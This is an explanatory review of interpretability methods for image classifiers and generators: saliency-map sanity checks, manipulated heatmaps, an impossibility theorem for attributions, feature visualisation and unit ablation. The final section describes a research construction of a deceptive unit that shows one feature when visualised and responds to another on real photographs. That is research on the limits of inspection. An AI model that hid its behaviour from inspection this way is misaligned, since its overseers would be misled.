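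- The same correlation for absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, spread and pattern of small patches.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a picture.

The data randomisation test compares the heatmaps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. The second network is trained until it gets more than 95% of its training images right. It can only do this by memorising the shuffled labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance.

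The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied Guided Backpropagation to an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's ages from their bones. The maps for the trained network and for a network with entirely random weights were practically indistinguishable. A later revision of the paper corrected a programming error in the Guided Backpropagation experiments and kept the conclusions.

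Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values it stayed high, and the bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input. Someone who looked only at the picture could easily mistake a map of a randomized network for a good explanation.

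Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Some of the heatmaps closely resembled this output. An edge detector will often outline the object that a person considers relevant, because objects have edges.

### Does a bigger change mean a better map?

After 2018 some researchers began using the randomisation test to rank methods, treating a larger change as a better result. Binder, Weber and colleagues argued against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Several of them had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, which did poorly in such rankings. This gave them a reason to object, but their argument does not depend on it.

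They first replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked Guided Backpropagation below those three methods.

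Part of the explanation lies in the similarity measure. For two patches A and B, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ(AB), the index is

SSIM = (2μ(A)μ(B) + C₁) / (μ(A)² + μ(B)² + C₁) × (2σ(AB) + C₂) / (σ(A)² + σ(B)² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches contain unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the second factor shrinks to C₂ / (σ(A)² + σ(B)² + C₂), which is close to zero. A method that produced random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, so a plain gradient map can score well partly because it is noisy.

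The test's result also depends on how the network is randomised. If the lower layers keep their trained weights and don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, the class scores barely changed, so there was little reason for a faithful map to change.

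Strongly active units also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues calculated how likely a group of weak activations is to contribute more to a unit above than a group of activations at least K times as strong. If both groups have the same number of activations and K = 10, the probability is at most about 3% by their formula.

Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation affects a map at all, but reject it as a way to rank methods that pass. This seems right. But their reply is a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, because the argument about trained lower layers cannot explain why the X-ray map persisted when every weight in the network was random.

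The choice of task also affects whether a method passes the sanity check. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed on these pictures, because their maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and looked different for a random one. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) later proposed two fixes to the original test. One averages out the noise, and the other replaces the comparison of two maps with a measure of how much more complicated a map becomes when the network is fully random.

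### Changing the class

Heatmaps of the same photograph for "husky" and for "sled" should normally differ. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this for Grad-CAM and four related methods. For each photograph, they drew one map for the network's most probable class and one for its second choice, then measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. A method passed on a given network if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%.

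On four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the five methods failed in 10 of the 20 combinations of method and network. Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks. In nine of the ten failures, the p-value rounded to 1, which happens when the overlaps tend to lie above 50%, so weak evidence alone probably doesn't explain those nine.

All five methods passed on the DenseNet network. When Williamson and colleagues computed the maps from a neighbouring layer, four of the five failed. The original layer used fewer than 20 of its grids of units for a typical class, while the neighbouring layer used nearly all of them. So the choice of layer, which most people would leave at its default, can determine whether a user gets class-specific maps or nearly interchangeable ones.

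Some of these failures are less damaging than others. A network's first and second choices are often similar things, such as two breeds of dog, and the same face may well be evidence for both. The maps are also coarse. For a standard photograph, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, one of the networks tested, has a grid of 7 by 7 positions, so 5% of the picture covers only about two and a half of them. All four networks were convolutional, so the experiment does not show how maps for transformers behave.

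Some forms of relevance propagation can produce almost the same heatmap for different classes. If the rule keeps only positive contributions (α = 1 and β = 0), each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose every layer turns a pair of scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). Starting from (1, 0) for one class, three layers give (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13). Starting from (0, 1) for another class, they give (1, 2), (4, 5) and (13, 14). After the usual rescaling, the two maps look almost alike. Randomising the top layers changes the starting scores in much the same way, so it also tends to have little effect on these maps.

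As a remedy, Williamson and colleagues propose removing the part of a class's gradient that is shared with the three classes the network most often confuses it with. Their method passed the test on all four networks. But when they deleted the 5% of pixels it ranked highest, VGG-19 lost 0.132 of its confidence on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM, an existing method. The pixels that distinguish a husky from similar dogs are not necessarily the ones that contribute most to the "husky" score.

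### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In the copyright case, the heatmap highlighted text that a person could read. Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim examined harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted artificial cues in training images, so they knew which networks relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes marked a cue in networks that did not rely on it.

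Researchers can easily miss a false alarm of this kind when they already suspect the cue. If they expect a network to use copyright tags, they will look at the corner of the picture and may take any bright spot there as confirmation. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this mistake by using the edited car photograph.

Heatmaps also make it hard to detect a network's reliance on cues that are rare or change position. Hinns and Martens note that a network may rely on a shortcut consistently without this showing in every map, and that nobody can review thousands of maps by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues had tried to automate the review by grouping similar maps. But according to Hinns and Martens, this mostly groups maps by the position of the highlighted area, so watermarks in four corners would probably end up in four groups.

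Hinns and Martens combine heatmaps with a second program that divides each photograph into named parts, then average the relevance of each part over many photographs. In a test with planted watermarks, the watermark's average relevance was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for an animal's mane and 0.0013 for its hooves. In another test, they trained two networks to recognise actions such as climbing and fishing, one on more varied scenes than the other. The person performing the action ranked first in only one of the six resulting lists. The approach makes a regular shortcut much easier to see, but it can assign relevance only to named parts. A blur over the whole background would not be listed unless somebody thought to include it.

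### Manipulated maps

In 2019 Dombrowski et al. showed that a person can choose what a heatmap will look like. They searched for tiny changes to a photograph's pixels that would make the heatmap more like a target picture while barely changing the network's output. The altered photograph looked unchanged to a human. In one case, the heatmap for a photograph of a dog spelled out a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated. Ghorbani et al. and Kindermans et al. had published related attacks in 2017.

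The attack works because a function can stay nearly level while its slope varies a great deal. Consider

F(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(1000x)

The function F(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) is practically a straight line, because the sine term never changes the output by more than 0.001. Its gradient, used here as the relevance score, is 1 + cos(1000x). This falls from 2 to 0 as x moves from 0 to 0.00314, while the output changes by only 0.003. Dombrowski and colleagues attributed the ease of manipulating heatmaps to the same property, which they described as the high curvature of the network's output. They made the maps harder to manipulate by replacing ReLU with a smoother function.

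In this example, the gradient at each point is correct, but it describes too small a neighbourhood to be of interest. The practical danger is greatest when someone has a motive to exploit this, such as a company that must justify its decisions with heatmaps and also controls the inputs.

### An impossibility theorem

A better method might avoid the failures described so far, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about a whole family of methods. The result applies when people use relevance scores to predict how the output would change if an input element were different. For example, a rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis.

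The theorem rests on these premises:

- The method is complete. Its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baseline.
- The method is linear in the following sense. If the network's output is just a sum of separate functions, one for each input element, then each element gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The question concerns a neighbourhood of the input, for instance incomes within 10% of the applicant's, and the baseline includes values outside it. A black image is usually far enough from any photograph to satisfy this.
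- The set of possible networks is rich enough. Whatever the behaviour inside the neighbourhood, the set must contain networks that behave in this way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, and linear models do not.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy the theorem's conditions on the method. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

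To define success, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses, say "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and has to decide between them from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among the networks that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

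specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Always rejecting the first hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two add up to 1 in each case, and by the theorem, no rule for reading the scores can achieve a higher sum.

The idea of the proof fits into a network with one input. Completeness then forces the score to equal F(x) − F(x′), whatever happens in between or nearby. Take x = 2 and a baseline of 0:

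| Network | F(0) | F(2) | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| x − 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Output rises |

The networks in the first two rows have the same score but respond in opposite ways. Those in the first and last rows are identical for every x above 1 but have different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under their premises, one can construct such pairs for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the input will increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

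A worst case can be rare, so the theorem alone does not show that these methods fail on networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at finding the direction of an effect and at finding inputs with an unusually large effect. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

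The image experiments tested single pixels, but hardly anyone uses a heatmap to learn what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter. The theorem extends to groups of elements, but the experiments do not show how often a heatmap misleads people about a whole region, such as a copyright tag.

The theorem does not apply to several questions. The gradient reliably describes the effect of a small enough change to the input, and most methods recover the behaviour of a linear model. A user who wants to know how a difference from a baseline divides among the inputs can use integrated gradients to calculate it, even if that division supports few predictions.

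Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a blunter approach for the rest, which is to change the input and run the network again. Suppose that the output can never change faster than L times the change in the input, and that one wants to detect an effect of size ε when an element increases by up to δ. With n random trials there are no false alarms, and the probability of detecting a real effect is at least

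1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, an input change of 5% and an output change of 1%, the bracket is 0.6, and five trials give a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of elements that vary together, and ten pixels take about 20,000. Removing the tag from a picture of a horse and pasting it onto a picture of a car was a version of this procedure that needed very few trials, because a heatmap had indicated a likely place to look.

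### What a faithful map still omits

Even a heatmap with correct scores omits the network's intermediate steps. Integrated gradients, for example, always assigns the same scores for two networks that give the same output for every input, so the map cannot show which of two different sequences of steps produced the output.

The map also leaves out how the inputs work together. Suppose one network computes x1 · x2 and another computes (x1 + x2)/2, and both inputs are 1. With a baseline of (0,0), integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input a score of 0.5 in both networks. But if x2 drops to 0, the first network's output falls to 0, while the second's falls only to 0.5. The scores don't show that in the first network, each input affects the output only when the other is nonzero.

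Finally, a heatmap shows where the network found relevant information but not which property mattered there. Hinns and Martens note that a map marks pixels as influential without indicating what they represent. If the relevance falls on a husky's eyes, the network may have used their colour, their shape or the contrast with the surrounding fur. Similarly, a map that highlights the copyright tag doesn't show whether the classifier responded to particular letters, to any small text, or to a pale horizontal strip near the edge. One would need further edits to find out.

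Elisha and colleagues attribute part of the confusion over heatmaps to people rarely saying which question a map is supposed to answer. They suggest choosing a reference frame and a level of detail beforehand. The reference frame determines whether the map should show all the evidence for a class ("Why husky?") or only what separates it from an alternative ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The level of detail matters because the features that make an animal a dog differ from those that make it a husky.

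Each kind of question needs its own test. For "Why a sports car and not a convertible?", Elisha and colleagues delete the marked pixels in steps, from 10% of the picture to 90%, and measure the difference between the probabilities of the two classes. If the marked pixels distinguish the classes, deleting them should shift the difference towards "convertible". The usual deletion test measures only the probability of the predicted class, so a map that marked the wheels, which both kinds of car have, would score well.

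This also affects how to interpret the overlap that Williamson and colleagues measured. If a network's top two classes for an image are husky and another sled dog, similar maps for the two may both be correct explanations of why each class scored highly, but they are useless for explaining why one scored higher than the other.

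## What a feature detector is and how one is found

A heatmap leaves out the steps between input and output, so finding those steps requires looking at the hidden units. If one unit becomes active whenever a photograph contains snow, and the network relies on this unit to recognise ski resorts, then detecting snow is one step in how the network works. Zednik's three conditions for a feature detector are sensitivity, relative uniqueness and causal efficacy.

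### Evidence for the three conditions

Zednik defines sensitivity as responding reliably when the feature is present. Taken literally, this definition would include a unit that is active for every input, so researchers also have to test inputs without the feature. They must also choose a threshold for what counts as a response, because an activation is a number rather than a yes or no.

Showing that a unit is unique requires comparing it with the other units, and trained networks often have many units for the same thing. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) counted 65 sofa units among the 512 units in one layer of a network that generates pictures of living rooms, so none of the 65 is unique. The definition allows a group of units to serve as the detector, but these 65 are about an eighth of the layer, which is a large group.

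To test causal efficacy, a researcher changes the unit's activation and checks whether the output changes. This is usually done by ablation, which sets the activation to zero and leaves the rest of the network alone. Looking at the inputs that activate a unit can't replace this test, as h3 in the small XOR network shows. h3 is active exactly when x1 is on, and no other hidden unit distinguishes (1,0) from (0,1), so it is a sensitive and unique indicator of x1. But its outgoing weight is zero, so ablating it leaves all four outputs unchanged.

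In convolutional networks, researchers usually count a whole grid as one unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" even more broadly, for any single number that depends on the input. This includes weighted combinations of neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a layer's activations into more interpretable components.

### Collecting the images that activate a unit most

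The simplest way to find a candidate feature detector is to run the network on thousands of images, sort them by one unit's activation, and look for what the top ten or twenty have in common. In a convolutional network, the researcher can also highlight the region of each image where the unit was most active.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that interpreting a unit from the images that activate it most leaves much to judgement. It is unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them, and perhaps only part of each image contributed to the activation. The top images can also misrepresent what the unit usually does. In *GAN Dissection*, people who saw a unit's top 20 images labelled it "sofa", but across 1,000 images the unit was active mostly on ceilings.

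Another drawback of real images is that features occur together. If most snowy photographs in a collection also show blue sky, the top images for a snow unit and a sky unit may look very similar.

### Activation maximisation

Erhan and colleagues proposed computing an image instead of searching for one. Let a(x) be the unit's activation for an input x. The goal is the input

x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

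where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit there might be no best image. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so if that sum is positive, doubling every pixel doubles it. With the limit, the best image for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its weights.

No such formula exists for units in deeper layers, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent:

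1. Start with an image of random pixels.
2. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image so that ‖x‖ is again equal to ρ.
5. Repeat until the activation barely increases.

The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes.

Erhan and colleagues maximised the sum that enters the unit's fixed function, rather than the function's result. This choice can matter, for example with h2 in the small network. At a starting point of (0.2, 0.3), h2 and its gradient are both zero, so a search on h2 would never move. The sum, x1 + x2 − 1.5, has a gradient of (1,1) everywhere, and with ρ = √2, a search on the sum ends at (1,1).

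In 2009 Erhan and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of network, using handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They started the search from nine random images per unit, and most of the nine led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced shapes resembling digits, while some units in the photograph networks produced corners. The researchers then fed each unit's pattern back into the network and recorded how strongly the other units responded. The patterns were mostly specific to their own units, which is evidence of uniqueness as well as sensitivity. But when the patches were enlarged to 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single pattern.

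*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described a different problem in GoogLeNet, a larger network trained to classify ImageNet images. Plain gradient ascent produced images full of noise and fine repetitive patterns, which activated the unit strongly but did not resemble anything in a photograph. Olah and colleagues did not fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring values, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

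The remedy is regularisation, which steers the search towards more natural images. One common form subtracts a penalty R(x) from the activation, with a number λ that sets how much the penalty counts:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λ·R(x)]

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) had already combined several new regularisation methods because earlier images were hard to recognise. Olah and colleagues sort the available methods into three families:

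- Frequency penalisation discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels, either through R(x) or by blurring the image at every step. It also suppresses genuine edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step. A pattern that only works at one exact position then gains little.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second, generative model considers realistic. The results look most like photographs, but the viewer cannot tell what came from the unit and what came from the second model.

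More regularisation makes a picture easier to recognise but weaker as evidence about the unit. A picture made without regularisation activates the unit but may show something that never occurs in practice. If the regularisation is very strong, the method amounts to searching a collection of photographs, where features that occur together are hard to separate.

Even a good picture shows only one strongly activating input. Olah and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet unit whose picture showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so fur texture was a better description. Photographs that activated the unit supported this description, including one of a spoon whose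 texture and colour resembled dog fur. Other units respond to several unrelated things, which is harder to deal with.

### Network Dissection

Choosing a name for a picture is still a matter of opinion. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer with labelled images and a score. They merged several existing collections into one, called Broden, whose labels cover more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels to which they apply. The procedure for one unit is as follows:

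1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every position in its grid.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels labelled for each concept.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union, or IoU:

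IoU = (pixels that are both marked and labelled) / (pixels that are marked, labelled or both)

For example, if a unit marks 10,000 pixels, 8,000 pixels are labeled "lamp", and 3,000 are both, the IoU is 3,000 / 15,000 = 0.2. Lamp pixels that the unit misses and other pixels that it marks both lower the score. Bau and colleagues gave each unit the label with the highest IoU and counted the unit as a detector if that score was above 0.04.

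That is a low threshold, because if the marked and labelled regions are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means they share less than 8% of their pixels. But a unit that traces an object's outline poorly can still be good at indicating whether the object is present. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later examined an aeroplane unit with an IoU of only 0.09. Its peak activation alone distinguished photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

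The fixed threshold also makes it harder for units to qualify as detectors of common concepts. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label. If grey covered a fifth of all pixels, a unit that marked only grey pixels could never count as a grey detector, because it marks only 0.5% of the positions and so could score at most about 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cut-off altered the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks, so the counts are better for comparisons than as absolute numbers.

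In *Network Dissection*, raters also judged the labels for AlexNet, an older image classifier, after it had been trained to recognise places. They found 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer interpretable. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden had too few words for simple textures and colours. The method cannot find a feature that has no label. In *GAN Dissection*, for instance, one unit consistently marked the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, but the procedure had no label for them.

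In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested whether any mixture of units would match a concept about as often as a single unit does. They rotated the activations of the 256 units they studied in AlexNet, replacing each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Olah and colleagues likewise found that random mixtures often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units. Single units were therefore a reasonable place to start in these networks.

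### Two units with the same picture

The small network has two units that none of these methods can tell apart. The table shows the inputs that maximise each hidden unit, the inputs that activate it, and the network's outputs when it is ablated. The intact network outputs 0, 1, 1, 0.

| Unit | Maximised by | Active for | Outputs at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (1,1) | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 0, 0, 0, −2 |
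| h2 | (1,1) | (1,1) | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| h3 | (1,0), (1,1) | (1,0), (1,1) | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

Both h1 and h2 reach their maximum at (1,1), so activation maximisation and a search through the four possible inputs each give the same result for both. But h1 also responds when only one input is on, while h2 does not.

Network Dissection would not distinguish h1 from h2 either. Suppose the feature is "both inputs on" and each unit's threshold is set so that its activation exceeds it on only a quarter of the inputs. That quarter is (1,1) for both units, so each gets a perfect IoU of 1. The high threshold discards the weaker responses that distinguish h1 from h2. With a threshold of zero, h2 would still score 1, but h1 would score 1/3.

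Ablation shows how the two units differ. Removing h2 changes only the output for (1,1), from 0 to 2, which fits its role of cancelling h1 when both inputs are on. Removing h1 lowers the outputs for all three nonzero inputs. The picture of (1,1) is correct for both units, but it does not show what either one does.

### Tree units in a generator of church pictures

*GAN Dissection* also centres on ablation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real photographs. Bau and colleagues studied generators, including one that had learned to produce pictures of churches and their surroundings. Its training photographs had no labels for trees, doors or anything else.

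Bau and colleagues first looked for units that matched trees. They used a separate network, trained to divide pictures into named objects, to mark the tree pixels in each generated picture. They then compared these pixels with the enlarged activations of each unit in the generator's fourth layer, again using IoU. This time they chose a separate threshold for each unit and concept, the one that gave the most information about where the concept appeared.

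A matching unit need not cause trees, and objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so they next looked for groups. For any group, they forced its units on in one copy of a picture and off in another. "On" meant the average activation at places where trees normally appear, and "off" meant zero. The average causal effect is

δ = (average tree cover with the units on) − (average tree cover with the units off)

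The layer has 512 units, so there are more than 10³⁵ possible groups of 20, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, starting from values based on IoU. They used gradient descent to raise δ while keeping the strengths small, then selected the 20 units with the highest strengths. Groups chosen this way removed more trees than groups chosen by IoU alone.

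Ablating more tree units made the trees in the generated pictures shrink and disappear, while the buildings stayed. Forcing the units on at other places made trees appear there, in a form that suited the surroundings. In the 2020 follow-up, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees by IoU reduced tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been, as if the trees had been hiding them. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so these 20 units were not the only source of trees.

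The tree units are active before the picture exists, so they help to produce trees rather than detect them. Zednik notes in a footnote that "feature-generators" would be a more accurate name. A detector is sensitive to a feature if it responds when the feature is in the input. For a generator, sensitivity could mean that the feature appears in the output when the unit is active, or that the unit is active when the feature appears, and one can hold without the other. Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that, in a generator of kitchen pictures, one unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Yet the generator often produced windows while this unit was inactive, so other units can presumably produce them too.

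### Removing artefacts, and objects that would not go away

The same technique can repair a generator that produces artefacts, such as patches of texture where there should be none. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of the 512 units in one layer, and in about ten minutes picked out 20 units whose pictures had visible artefacts. They ablated these units and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. It fell from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas ablating 20 randomly chosen units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired picture more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation.

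The random ablation is a good control because it rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units would help. But the distance was calculated on 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the artefact units, so the improvement in an average picture was probably smaller.

Some objects were harder to remove than others. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating a group of 20 units could erase most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which group was chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but about as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned which objects a scene must contain, such as chairs in a conference room or windows in a bedroom, which building codes require.

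This is plausible, but the generator may also have had more units for these objects than the experiment removed. Each group had 20 units, but in a generator of dining rooms, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables. To decide between the two explanations, one could enlarge the group until the chairs disappeared and check whether the rest of the room remained.

Forcing units on also had limits. When Bau and colleagues activated 20 door units at one position after another in the church pictures, doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style matched the building. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The change to the fourth layer was the same everywhere, but its effect on later layers was larger near buildings and smaller near trees and sky. The 20 units therefore contribute to a door but are not sufficient for one, and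 Bau and colleagues could not say how the later layers suppress it.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

The 2020 study also covered VGG-16, a convolutional network whose units can properly be called detectors. The network had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with 53.3% accuracy. Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to the 512 units of its last convolutional layer and found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours, although the training labels named only scenes.

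To find out which units mattered for recognizing ski resorts, the researchers removed one unit at a time and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from all other scenes. They ranked the units using the training photographs, then removed whole groups of units and, without retraining the network, tested it on photographs held back from training. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

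| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last two rows show that removing 20 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but barely affected its recognition of other scenes. With the other 492 units removed, those 20 were nearly enough to recognise ski resorts. The pattern held on average across all 365 scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy for that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

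These numbers help explain an earlier result that seemed to count against feature detectors. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units did. But a unit can be crucial for one class and still have little effect on overall accuracy. The test set had equal numbers of photographs for all 365 scenes, so even if the network got every ski resort wrong, those errors would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points.

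The ablations show that the groups of units affect the network's output, and the labels are some evidence that individual units respond to what they are labelled as detecting. Together, these results do not show that the network uses the snow unit because it responds to snow. A unit labelled "snow" might also respond to white walls, and ablating it would remove that contribution too. Bau and colleagues found a second connection between the labels and the output. They altered a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that it looked unchanged to a person, but the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, people's heads and sofas in places where the picture contained none of these.

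## Where single units and their pictures mislead

In the small XOR network, h1 and h2 have the same picture but different roles. Researchers have tested how much people can learn from such pictures about the units of a large image classifier.

### Can people predict a unit's response from its pictures?

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues gave people a prediction task about units in Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Each participant first saw nine reference images for one unit, then two copies of a photograph that strongly activates it, each with a square patch over a different place. The researchers had put one patch where it left the unit's activation highest and the other where it left it lowest. The participant had to pick the copy with the higher activation, which a random guess would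 get right 50% of the time.

The study had 323 online participants, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task, as experts.

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that strongly activate the unit | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Such photographs, blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
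| None | 60% | 62% |

The abstract gives 68% for the synthetic images. On either figure, they helped a little, about as much as ordinary photographs did. People did better than chance even without references, probably because a patch over the main object is likely to matter. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object scores 63% without any information about the unit, and people with the visualisations scored only about four percentage points higher.

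This result counts against the claim that synthetic images are better at separating features that occur together in photographs. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people chose between two different photographs, and natural examples even helped them more than synthetic ones did.

Results varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. People found the task easy for one unit, which apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern, but for most units they were close to chance or just above it. The task also limits how well anyone can do. A square patch of fixed size may cover only part of the relevant feature, and accuracy tended to be lower when the two patches had similar effects.

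*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared image models in follow-up experiments with human viewers. Single units were no easier to interpret when the model or dataset was larger, or when the architecture or training scheme was different. The comparison left out the largest vision model of the time because its weights were not public.

### Pictures that have nothing to do with the unit's behaviour

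People in these experiments may have struggled with accurate pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a picture can also be entirely wrong about how a unit responds to photographs. They did this by building a deceptive unit, A, out of two ordinary ones. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 if the network's input is a natural photograph and 0 if it is a synthetic visualisation. With a very large constant k, the circuit amounts to

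B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F, which means that A responds to feathers but not to doughnuts. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Activation maximisation starts from random noise, which is easy for E to distinguish from a photograph, and the image remains recognisably synthetic at every later step. E therefore stays at 0, the search moves towards an image of a doughnut, and a viewer concludes that A detects doughnuts.

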